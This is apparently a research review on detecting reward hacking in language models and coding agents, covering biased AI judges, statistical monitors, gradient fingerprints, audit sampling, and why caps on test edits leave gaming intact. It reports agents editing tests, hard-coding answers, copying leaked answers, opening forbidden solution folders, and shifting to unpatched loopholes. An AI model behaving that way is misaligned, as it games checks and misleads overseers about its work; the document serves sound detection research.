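No gaming appeared in two of the eight runs. The model did not learn to add warm closings when following instructions or to use the three-part structure when answering health questions, and the biased and clean scores stayed close together. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced those features by chance, so training had little to reinforce. A flat statistic is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable bias, since the same policy might learn to exploit the bias in a longer run.

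In the gamed runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, but on a sample from 24 training steps it differed from the researchers' own scores by only 0.095 on average.

Broad benchmarks were a much less reliable sign. The table gives results for the instruction-following runs on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers to general requests.

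| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained with no planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Words such as "empower" | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Three-part structure | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model did worst on IFBench and best on Arena-Hard. The problem was milder in two of the health runs, where the models that learned "feel free" and the warm closing scored three to four points below the cleanly trained model on health questions but almost exactly the same on Arena-Hard. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits as the biased judge. If so, an average of one AI judge's scores can hide gaming that another AI judge rewarded.

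### Finding the onset without knowing the bias

Both statistics require knowing the bias in advance, but in a real training run a team would have to work out what to count. So the researchers gave a language-model agent only the training logs, which contained the step, prompt, answer, total reward and scoring criteria. They did not tell the agent which feature they had planted or how much of the reward came from it.

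The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes a pattern that might explain the difference, and counts that pattern at several points in training. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count starts to rise. The agent thus picks its own constraint feature and uses the policy's early outputs as the baseline.

The best version detected all six cases of gaming, and its estimates of when gaming began were off by a total of 120 steps. Of those, 82 came from the run with the three-part structure, which spread so gradually that the reference onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The average error in the other five runs was under eight steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also detected every case, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps.

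A simpler monitor read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed all three health runs. Showing it the reward for each example did not help. It judged each step separately, and a polite closing is unremarkable in any one answer. Polite closings become suspicious only when almost every answer has one and the early answers did not.

The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than at describing it. In the run with the warm closing, its estimate was only seven steps off, but it called the pattern "meta-commentary padding". A person would still need to read some outputs before deciding how to repair the reward.

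In a development run that did not count toward these results, the agent used a different language model and compared mainly the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the gaming but placed the onset at step 631, the end of training, whereas the reference onset was step 116. A team that returned to a checkpoint just before step 631 would have kept nearly all of the gaming.

The test also doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate, because all six scored runs contained gaming. Style changes during training in healthy runs too, and the agent might find some of those changes suspicious. The researchers note that their successful cases mainly involved gaming that left visible traces in words, structures and templates. They caution that subtler, semantic gaming may require closer comparison of meaning, stronger outside evaluation or human reviewers.

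### Response length and early anomaly detection

Researchers tracked surface statistics before anyone planted biases in AI judges. One of the best known is response length in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score outputs. People often prefer more detailed answers, so the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy trained on its scores then writes longer answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) credits Shen and colleagues with first revealing this bias.

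Average length is easy to compute and compare with the model before training, but a rise is ambiguous because a longer answer may simply be more complete. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well length identifies individual outputs that a policy had padded to raise its reward. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gamed output ranks above a randomly chosen non-gamed one, where 0.5 is chance. Length scored 0.79, which makes it useful but far from decisive, even when the gaming consists of writing more.

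Later researchers tried to remove the length bias as well as track it. Some penalized length directly, and others trained reward models with a separate component for it. Miao and colleagues instead trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, and policies trained with it wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. Once a team has corrected for length, though, average length can no longer serve as a warning about other kinds of gaming.

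*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) posed the detection problem more generally, as determining whether an unknown policy is misaligned, given a trusted one. Its baseline detectors measured the distance between the two policies' action distributions, so nobody had to name a suspicious action in advance. However, a large distance can also mean that the unknown policy is better than the trusted one.

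In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on video games, simulated robots, navigation tasks and a few environments designed to provoke reward gaming. One detector learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags episodes that are unusually hard to predict. Another compares the ratio of proxy reward to true performance with the median ratio in normal episodes, and a third checks for a falling correlation between proxy reward and true performance.

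Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. The combined system caught 81.7% of the gamed episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were gamed. These are good results, but two of the detectors need a measurement of the true objective, which a team supervising a coding agent usually lacks. For another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as gamed when at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and leave those episodes out of the accuracy figures. The figures here come from the paper's six original detectors, not from the "evaluator stress tests" mentioned in the new title of its 2026 version.

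### Distance from the model before training

A team that doesn't know which pattern to count can let a reward model supply the features. In the method of Miao and colleagues, called InfoRM, the reward model compresses each answer into a list of numbers that keeps what predicts human preference and discards much of the rest. The baseline is the supervised model, which has learned from example answers but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers over the supervised model's answers. For an answer s from the trained policy, the squared **Mahalanobis distance** is

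d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures how unusual an answer is relative to the spread of the supervised answers in each direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 5 in another, a shift of 5 is five standard deviations in the first direction, which is extreme, but only one in the second, which is ordinary.

If the supervised model's answers follow a normal distribution, d² has a known distribution, so each answer gets a p-value, the probability that a supervised answer would lie at least as far out. The aggregate statistic is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01, which should be about 1% for an unchanged model.

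This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that gamed the reward. To check that the outliers were gamed, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers that were too cautious, off-target, or wordy and repetitive. The labelled answers lay far from the supervised model's answers, while the policy's other answers stayed close. The pattern held for four language models on 15 datasets. This is good evidence for the kinds of gaming GPT-4 was asked to label, but an answer with an error that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal.

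The result also depends on how the reward model represents the answers. In a standard reward model, some outliers were not gamed, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the statistic works only with their compressed version. Even in that version, straight-line distance, which ignores the normal spread of answers, mixed gamed answers with normal ones. Measuring how far the policy has moved is therefore not enough, and KL divergence has the same problem.

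Beigi and colleagues instead try to recover what the policy learned to maximize. They rely on the exponential tilt, in which training multiplies the old model's probabilities by exp(R/β), where R is the reward. If this holds, the ratio of new to old probabilities reveals R, up to a constant for each prompt. They estimate R by training a scorer to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four from the old model. In tests with known rewards, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

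Beigi and colleagues next split the reconstructed reward into many small features, such as "restates the question" or "adds an unnecessary caveat". For each feature, they average its contribution to the reward over a set of known gamed answers, subtract its average over ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation over ordinary answers. If the result is above 2 and the feature raises the reward on gamed answers, they treat the feature as a sign of gaming. For example, a feature that adds an average of 0.1 to the reward on ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an average of 0.6 on gamed answers gets 2.5. They then add up the contributions of the flagged features to give each new answer a gaming score.

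The table compares the AUROC of this score with those of the proxy reward and a simple rule for each kind of gaming. In the synthetic case, a separate reward stood in for true quality.

| Kind of gaming | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Reconstructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimization | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

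The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known gamed examples, so it is better for finding more cases of a known problem than for discovering a new one. The features flagged for padding were also largely different from those flagged for excessive caution, so examples of one may not help much with finding the other. The analysis runs after training has finished, when the team has already paid to train the gamed model.

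### Shortcuts that leave the text looking normal

A policy can also get the rewarded answer without doing the task. The survey by Wang and colleagues explains that this is harder to see because a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a careful derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. Nothing then pushes the policy toward a recognisable style.

Some task shortcuts leave a record elsewhere. When the coding agent edits a test file, the list of changed files shows the edit, even if the code looks normal. Reading a leaked answer from the prompt leaves no such record. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this case for mathematics and programming in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared disguised as a problem ID, and the trained model often used it while writing out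 a plausible solution.

Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one shows which answers were gamed, because a model that had really solved the problem would still get it right. Aggregate accuracy fell sharply under this test. On mathematics, the trained model scored 67.9% when the correct answer was leaked, but only 5.7% when an answer had to be right under both the correct and the incorrect leak. The figures for programming were 81.9% and 16.2%. Training on prompts without leaks gave true accuracies of 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on programming, so the shortcut had largely displaced real problem-solving.

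The coding agent's hidden tests allow a similar comparison. But such comparisons work only if the team has tests the agent can't read, or already suspects the leak and can change it.

Text statistics were almost useless here for telling gamed answers from honest ones. At step 5 of the mathematics run, gamed answers averaged 299 words and honest ones 288. At step 10, gamed answers were the shorter group, averaging 282 words against 292 for honest ones. Character and sentence counts were no more helpful.

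Wang, Pham and colleagues therefore looked inside the model. For each answer, they computed the gradient, meaning the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. The idea is that copying a leaked answer and working out a solution involve different computations, even if the text looks similar. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for a small set of added weights in five of the model's layers.
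2. Compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a fixed length.
3. Sort all the answers into two clusters with similar gradients.
4. Inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster, and decide which cluster is mostly gamed.

The method then scores each answer by its distance from the average fingerprint of each of the two clusters. It compares a gamed answer with other answers from the same model, so it needs no trusted model as a baseline.

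F1 was around 80% on programming, compared with about 60% for TRACE, which checks how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer. A language model monitor that read each answer and looked for gaming reached only about 10%. That last comparison is somewhat unfair because the monitor was Qwen2.5-32B, while GPT-5.3 inspected the cluster samples. A stronger monitor might have done much better.

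On mathematics, the fingerprints worked early and then failed. F1 was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.67 at step 15, but fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of the answers were gamed. The clustering algorithm tends to make groups of similar size, so when few honest answers remain, it splits the gamed answers between the two clusters instead of separating them from the honest ones.

By contrast, the coding agent's rate of test edits becomes easier to distinguish from the human rate of 5% as gaming spreads, because this baseline does not change with the policy. Fingerprints are most useful early, when honest and gamed answers are both common. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection also matters most then, since a team can still intervene before gaming becomes dominant.

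### Errors of substance

The same paper includes the closest test of gaming through bad reasoning. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice logic problems and based the reward only on whether it chose the correct letter. Because each problem had only a few options, the model could earn the reward by guessing and then writing an argument that didn't support the answer. GPT-5 read each response and labelled it as gamed if the reasoning contained a serious error.

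Gradient fingerprints distinguished gamed from honest responses well here too, with F1 between 77% and 83% from step 5 to step 25. Length was again a weak signal, with gamed responses averaging 441 words at step 5 and honest ones 431. An internal statistic can therefore reflect a difference in reasoning quality that doesn't show up in word counts.

However, the labels do not distinguish gaming from ordinary mistakes. A model that tries to reason correctly, makes an error and happens to choose the right letter gets the same label as one that guesses and invents a justification. The experiment also used problems that GPT-5 could check, so the statistic mainly saves the expense of running a strong judge on every response. The result may not carry over to claims that no available judge can assess.

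Medical advice is a more worrying case. An answer with a wrong dose can have the same length, tone and structure as a correct one, and a judge that can't detect the error will reward both. CHERRL's health runs don't test this directly, because its planted features were all patterns that a text rule could match. Answer quality did fall in those runs. The self-praising model scored 36.1 on health questions, against 47.4 for the model trained without the bias, and its self-praise was easy to count. If the score had fallen by the same eleven points without the policy adding any visible pattern, shortcut prevalence would have stayed flat.

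The same set-up could test such a case by planting a judge that favours a particular false claim. The researchers would still see the reward gap rise, because they would know which claim earned the bonus. The harder test would be to have an agent find the claim from the logs alone, since a false claim in a few relevant answers is much less conspicuous than a closing phrase in nearly all of them.

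## How many outputs does it take to notice gaming?

The experiments so far mostly involved large shifts, such as a phrase that spread to most of a policy's answers. A small shift is harder to notice because the rate in any sample differs somewhat from the policy's true rate. A power calculation estimates how many outputs a test needs to distinguish a real shift from chance variation.

### Large and small shifts

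Suppose the coding agent's team knows that 5% of human changes edit a test file and wants to find out whether the agent's rate is higher. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agent's rate is still 5%. It also wants 80% **power**, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has risen to p. The usual approximation for the number of outputs is

n = [ (1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.05) ]².

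The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Agent's true rate of test edits | Rise | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 points | 22 |
| 6% | 1 point | 3,100 |
| 5.1% | 0.1 points | 296,000 |

Detecting a rise in the rate that is one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many outputs, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. At a true rate of 5%, for example, the rate measured over n outputs is typically off by about 0.22/√n.

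The approximation is rough for small samples. An exact calculation for the rise to 20% gives 27 outputs, with four or more test edits triggering the alarm. The table also treats the 5% as known. If the team had to estimate it from a sample of human work, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 6,400 changes from humans and 6,400 from the agent.

### Finding a single case

A reviewer who recognises gaming on sight needs to see only one gamed output to know that gaming happens. If a share r of outputs is gamed, n random outputs include at least one gamed output with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

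Among current agents, r varies widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four random runs at the higher rate have a 98% chance of including at least one cheat. At 0.8%, it takes 373 runs to reach a 95% chance.

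The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. A test of that size easily separates the best models from the worst but can't rank models a few points apart.

If a reviewer finds no gaming in n runs, the true rate r is probably below 3/n. At a higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − r)ⁿ, would be less than 5%. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a gaming rate of 3%, nearly four times that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

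These figures assume that the reviewer never mistakes honest work for gaming. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, then 1,000 outputs with a gaming rate of 0.8% produce about ten false flags and eight correct ones. A single flagged output is then weak evidence of gaming, and the team must again compare rates.

### Counting planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a set of text games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution or a bug in the game's source code. A program records every use of a shortcut, so cases can be counted without a reviewer. Across 12 models, the average rate of shortcut use ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. Some of the recorded cases may be innocent, since an agent can open a file out of curiosity.

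*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to 89 coding and terminal tasks. Each task has an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, along with a note saying agents should not explore it. The table shows how many runs used the folder under three of the five instructions tested.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
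|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30 of 87 | 27 of 88 | 41 of 86 |
| General warning against hacking | 14 of 88 | 15 of 86 | 52 of 87 |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0 of 89 | 1 of 88 | 6 of 86 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.4%, so it is not evidence that the model behaves better than Claude Opus 5, which had one case. Gemini's rise from 41 to 52 could also be chance. If the general warning had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in nine. The drops to near zero are far too large to be chance. All the rates are lower bounds, because an agent that cheats in an unplanned way is counted as honest.

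Automatic counting makes large samples practical, but outputs from the same session may add little independent information. In the May study, three models played Wordle in sessions of ten games, remembering the earlier games in the session. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. Twenty sessions contain 200 games, but they would provide only 20 independent observations if every session were entirely honest or entirely gamed.

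The standard correction for correlated outputs multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per session and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same session. With ten outputs per session and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 17,000 outputs instead of 3,100.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a team's agents can see each other's work, a high rate of cheating in one network may come from a few early cases that spread. The team would need several separate networks to estimate how often this happens.

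### When reading beats counting

Suppose the coding agent still makes legitimate test edits in 5% of its outputs and any further test edits are gamed. The next table shows how much work each of three methods takes to have an 80% chance of noticing the gaming.

| True rate of test edits | Outputs to count | Random outputs to read | Test edits to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 | 161 | 9 |
| 5.1% | 296,000 | 1,609 | 82 |

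Noticing a rise one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as much counting but only ten times as much reading. Reading is therefore cheaper when gaming is rare enough, even though each review takes far longer than running a script. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni paid about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, or $1.12 each. At that price, and if a review costs $100, noticing the rise to 6% costs about $3,500 by counting and $16,300 by reading random outputs. For the rise to 5.1%, counting costs $333,000 and reading $163,000. Counting compares better if the outputs already exist, as they do during training or after deployment.

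Reading only the test edits is cheaper than either, at about $1,100 and $10,000 including the runs. The script narrows the search, and the reviewer decides which edits were justified. But this reviewer will never see a hard-coded answer, so the team also needs to read a random sample of outputs.

### Correcting a cheap detector with an audit

A team can also run an imperfect detector on every output and have a person check a small random sample. **Prediction-powered inference** combines the two:

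estimated rate = share flagged by the detector + average of (reviewer's label − detector's label) in the audit,

where each label is 1 for gamed and 0 for honest.

For example, after the coding agent moves to harder tasks, the hidden tests flag 44% of outputs although only 40% are gamed, because they misjudge a fifth of gamed outputs and a fifth of honest ones. In an audit of 200 random outputs, a reviewer would on average find 16 gamed outputs that the tests missed and 24 honest ones that they flagged. The correction is (16 − 24)/200, or −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 44% to the correct 40%. The team doesn't need to know the tests' error rates, because the audit measures the net error on current outputs.

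The gain in precision depends on how often the detector's labels match the reviewer's. Here they differ on a fifth of outputs, so the estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the audit alone. If they differed on only 2% of outputs, the standard error would be about 1 point, and matching that precision without the detector would take about 2,400 reviews instead of 200.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detectors with human review on programming problems. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. A team might therefore do better auditing such a judge than writing more hidden tests, at least for gaming that is obvious to a reader.

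The audit has to include outputs that the detector did not flag. NIST, the US standards institute, had people validate every case of successful cheating it reported from its transcript reviews. This removes false alarms but can't find cases that the tool missed. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated its monitor's miss rate from cheating people had found by hand, and treats its results as lower bounds. Cases that people happen to find may be easier to detect than average, so the true miss rate could be higher. A random sample of unflagged outputs avoids this bias, but the sample must be large if gaming is rare. If a reviewer finds nothing in 300 unflagged outputs, up to about 1% of all unflagged outputs could still be gamed.

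### Many statistics and many checks

A team that doesn't know what form gaming will take may monitor 20 statistics at once. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of statistics. Testing each of the 20 at 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the statistics are related. This roughly doubles the number of outputs needed, from 22 to 40 for the rise to 20%, and from 3,100 to 6,600 for the rise to 6%. Adding statistics therefore increases the number of outputs needed much less than trying to detect smaller shifts does.

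A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then raises an alarm for the largest p-value that is at or below its limit and for all smaller ones. This suits a team that can investigate a few false leads.

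Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level on each week's new outputs has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model endpoints for over four months. With more than half a million checks, a 5% threshold would have produced about 27,000 false alarms. The researchers reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and they found 37 changes. Such a high threshold works for abrupt changes but would miss a slow rise in gaming. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as balancing false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change.

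Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a test that remains valid however often the team looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the coding agent, start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the rate of test edits has risen from 5% to 20%:

- Each test edit multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4.
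- Every other output multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84.

If the rate is still 5%, these bets break even on average. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the rate is 20%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.14 per output, which is the KL divergence between the two rates, so the stake reaches 20 after a little over 21 outputs on average.

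The bet has to suit the actual shift. If the rate has risen only to 6%, a bet on 20% loses money and will probably never trigger an alarm, while a bet on 6% takes about 3,000 outputs to trigger one. Richter and colleagues therefore train a small neural network on the earlier batches to choose each bet.

Richter and colleagues tested their method on models whose safety training they had partly undone, using a toxicity score as the behaviour to monitor. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected nearly 80% of even the smallest changes, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. False alarms stayed below 5%. When they replaced one model with a better translator, the test nearly always detected the change after 100 samples. They warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely trigger.

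### Changes that have nothing to do with gaming

A more sensitive test can also raise alarms about changes that have nothing to do with gaming. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two sets of text come from the same distribution. Their best test counts how often two completions have the same word or word fragment in the same position, and compares matches within each set with matches between the sets. With ten completions for each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking or storing a model's weights less precisely. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models differed from the published versions.

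When a model was fine-tuned on computer code, the test also detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, more than half of the time after a single pass through the training data. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change a policy, so a team that applied this test to the coding agent would eventually get an alarm whether or not the agent gamed its reward. Richter and colleagues' version has a tolerance that lets the team ignore differences up to a chosen size, but it could still miss gaming that causes a small shift and raise an alarm over a large shift that is harmless.

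Even a specific statistic can shift when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 3% of bug fixes and 23% of redesigns legitimately need a test edit. If 90% of tasks are bug fixes and the rest are redesigns, the overall rate is 5%. If the share of bug fixes falls to 70%, the rate rises to 9% without any gaming, and 225 outputs are enough for an 80% chance of a false alarm. A change in the mix can also hide gaming. If all the tasks become bug fixes and the agent starts gaming 2% of them by editing tests, the overall rate stays at 5%.

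The team can avoid both errors by comparing rates separately for each type of task, or by averaging the new rates weighted by the old mix of tasks. Either way, the estimate for redesigns may be based on few outputs.

In both studies of planted shortcuts, agents generally hacked more on harder tasks, so the same policy may game more when its tasks get harder. A hacking rate measured on one benchmark is also a poor guide to the rate on another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other tests. Hacking rates were 78% to 100% on one, which can be passed only by cheating, and at most 2% on the other.

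Giving the reference model and the trained agent the same tasks removes differences in task mix and can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose both make identical legitimate edits to tests, but the agent also makes a gamed edit on 1% of tasks. With 670 shared tasks, there is an 80% chance of at least five differences, all of them extra edits by the agent. If neither model were more prone to edit tests, the agent would be the one with the extra edit in five out of five differences only 3% of the time. Real agents vary from run to run, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

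*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this paired design to look for changes in traits such as self-interest. Each of the two main question sets has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question are related, so the analysis counts each question as one observation, not six. The method also compares two samples from an unchanged model to check that the measured difference is close to zero. It reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points.

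In a preliminary run, two of seven traits clearly shifted, but the overall score did not move. If the traits count equally, a seven-point change in one trait moves the overall score by one point.

The conditions of a test can matter more than the number of outputs sampled. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Sampling more outputs with reasoning on would have given a more precise estimate of almost no change.

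## How can a policy meet every constraint and still game its reward?

Collecting more outputs makes the measured rate more precise, but this helps detect gaming only if gaming changes the rate. If a team caps the coding agent's test edits at the human rate of 5%, it can confirm to any precision that the agent meets the cap, even though the agent may still be gaming more than a quarter of its outputs.

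### What the constraint leaves unchanged

The best policy under the usual KL-penalized objective, π_R, is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Dierking and colleagues show that any other policy π scores lower on this objective by exactly β KL(π‖π_R). If the team constrains the average of φ, the best policy that meets the constraint is therefore the one closest to π_R in this KL divergence.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that this closest policy is an exponential tilt. Let t be the tilt of π_R that meets the target exactly, and let q be any other policy that does. Then

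KL(q‖π_R) = KL(q‖t) + KL(t‖π_R).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q‖t) is zero only when q is the same as t, so every other choice is further away. The best constrained policy is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λφ(x, y))/β).

Take two outputs for the same task that have the same φ. The factor exp(−λφ/β) is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

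π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

There is no λ in this ratio. However strict the constraint, the two outputs keep the odds that the reward alone gave them.

This is why the coding agent's honest and hard-coded outputs, which all have φ = 0, kept their three-to-one ratio in the earlier calculation. A complete ban on test edits would not change that ratio either.

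| | No constraint | Test edits capped at 5% | No test edits at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test edits, all gamed | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers | 20% | 23.75% | 25% |
| Honest work | 60% | 71.25% | 75% |
| Total gaming | 40% | 28.75% | 25% |

The cap helps somewhat, but even a complete ban on test edits would leave a quarter of the outputs gamed and would block the legitimate edits that some tasks need. Under the 5% cap, the agent edits tests at the same rate as humans, so an alarm on this statistic would not go off, even though the human edits all had a good reason and the agent's are all gamed. The agent's edits are still all gamed under the cap because none was legitimate before it, and the tilt reduces the probability of every test edit by the same factor.

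The table pools all tasks, but the cap can be less effective when tasks differ. Suppose again that one task in eight is hard, that the agent edits tests on 10% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, and that it hard-codes the answer on every hard task where it doesn't edit a test. Capping the overall rate of test edits at 5% raises hard-coding on hard tasks from 10% to 65%. Total gaming falls only to about 34%, because the probability taken from a test edit goes to other outputs for the same task.

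The unchanged mix matches the result that Dierking and colleagues proved for perspectives. They see it as an advantage because the policy keeps the answers that the reward favours, but when the reward is flawed, the same property preserves the gaming. They also show that as the KL penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers within each perspective. Suppose the reference model passes a task's visible tests by honest work 1% of the time and by hard-coding 3% of the time. With a very weak penalty, three-quarters of the outputs that don't edit the tests will be hard-coded, even if the rate of test edits stays on target.

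The theorem assumes that training can reach any distribution over outputs. A real network has shared weights, so making one output less likely also affects others, and Dierking and colleagues say that their practical method isn't guaranteed to preserve the mix. The objective also scores the alternatives almost equally. Replacing every removed test edit with honest work would add only 0.004 nats to the distance from π_R. With β = 0.1, that changes the objective by 0.0004, whereas passing the tests gives a reward of 1. Actual training could easily end with either less or more hard-coding than the formula predicts.

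### Gaming that moves to another form

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with tests it could cheat on in three ways: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting the program early, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. By step 180, the model was cheating on about 40% of problems. The researchers then made three copies of the model and patched two of the three loopholes in each, without telling the model.

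Sixty steps later, the model was using the one remaining trick on 61%, 54% and 49% of problems in the three copies, and that trick made up 85–91% of the cheating in each. If the tricks had been equally common at the switch, removing two and rescaling the rest would have left cheating at about 18%. But the model was still learning, and the remaining trick still earned reward. In ordinary training with all three loopholes open, cheating levelled off near 65%, so patching two had achieved little. A patch is stricter than a cap because the patched trick earns nothing. I would therefore not expect a cap to do better.

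Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar shift after penalizing length. They trained a small language model with a reward model's score minus λ for every hundred tokens, which has the same form as r − λφ. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice scores did not change. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

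λ cancels only between outputs with the same φ, so a penalty on length can still affect other traits. It changes the balance between short and long answers, and anything correlated with length changes too. Suppose 80% of short answers sound confident and 40% of long ones do. If the share of short answers rises from 50% to 90%, the share of confident answers rises from 60% to 76%, even though the rates within each group stay the same. Caveats make answers longer, so a correlation like this is likely in practice.

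Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the team knows the true reward of every response in the set. For the coding agent, old changes might confirm that a revised reward ranks honest fixes above test edits, but they would not show what the agent writes after training on that reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring several features, along with correctness, on the outputs of a policy optimized for the corrected reward.

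### Errors that cancel

An average can also be right overall even when it is wrong within every part, as could happen with the coding agent's earlier mix of 90% bug fixes and 10% redesigns.

| Type of task | Human rate of test edits | Agent's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 3% | 5.5% |
| Redesigns | 23% | 0.5% |
| All tasks | 5% | 5% |

The agent edits too many tests in bug fixes, which usually don't need test edits, and almost none in redesigns, where old tests often need to change, so the errors cancel exactly in the overall edit rate. An agent can produce this kind of result without any strategy, because a single overall cap doesn't control which tasks the remaining edits fall on.

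Splitting the data by type of task exposes the problem here, but splitting by one attribute at a time isn't always enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by either attribute alone. But it rejects every black woman and every white man. The coding agent could similarly game only the bug fixes in Python and the redesigns in Java, which splitting by type of task or by programming language alone could miss.

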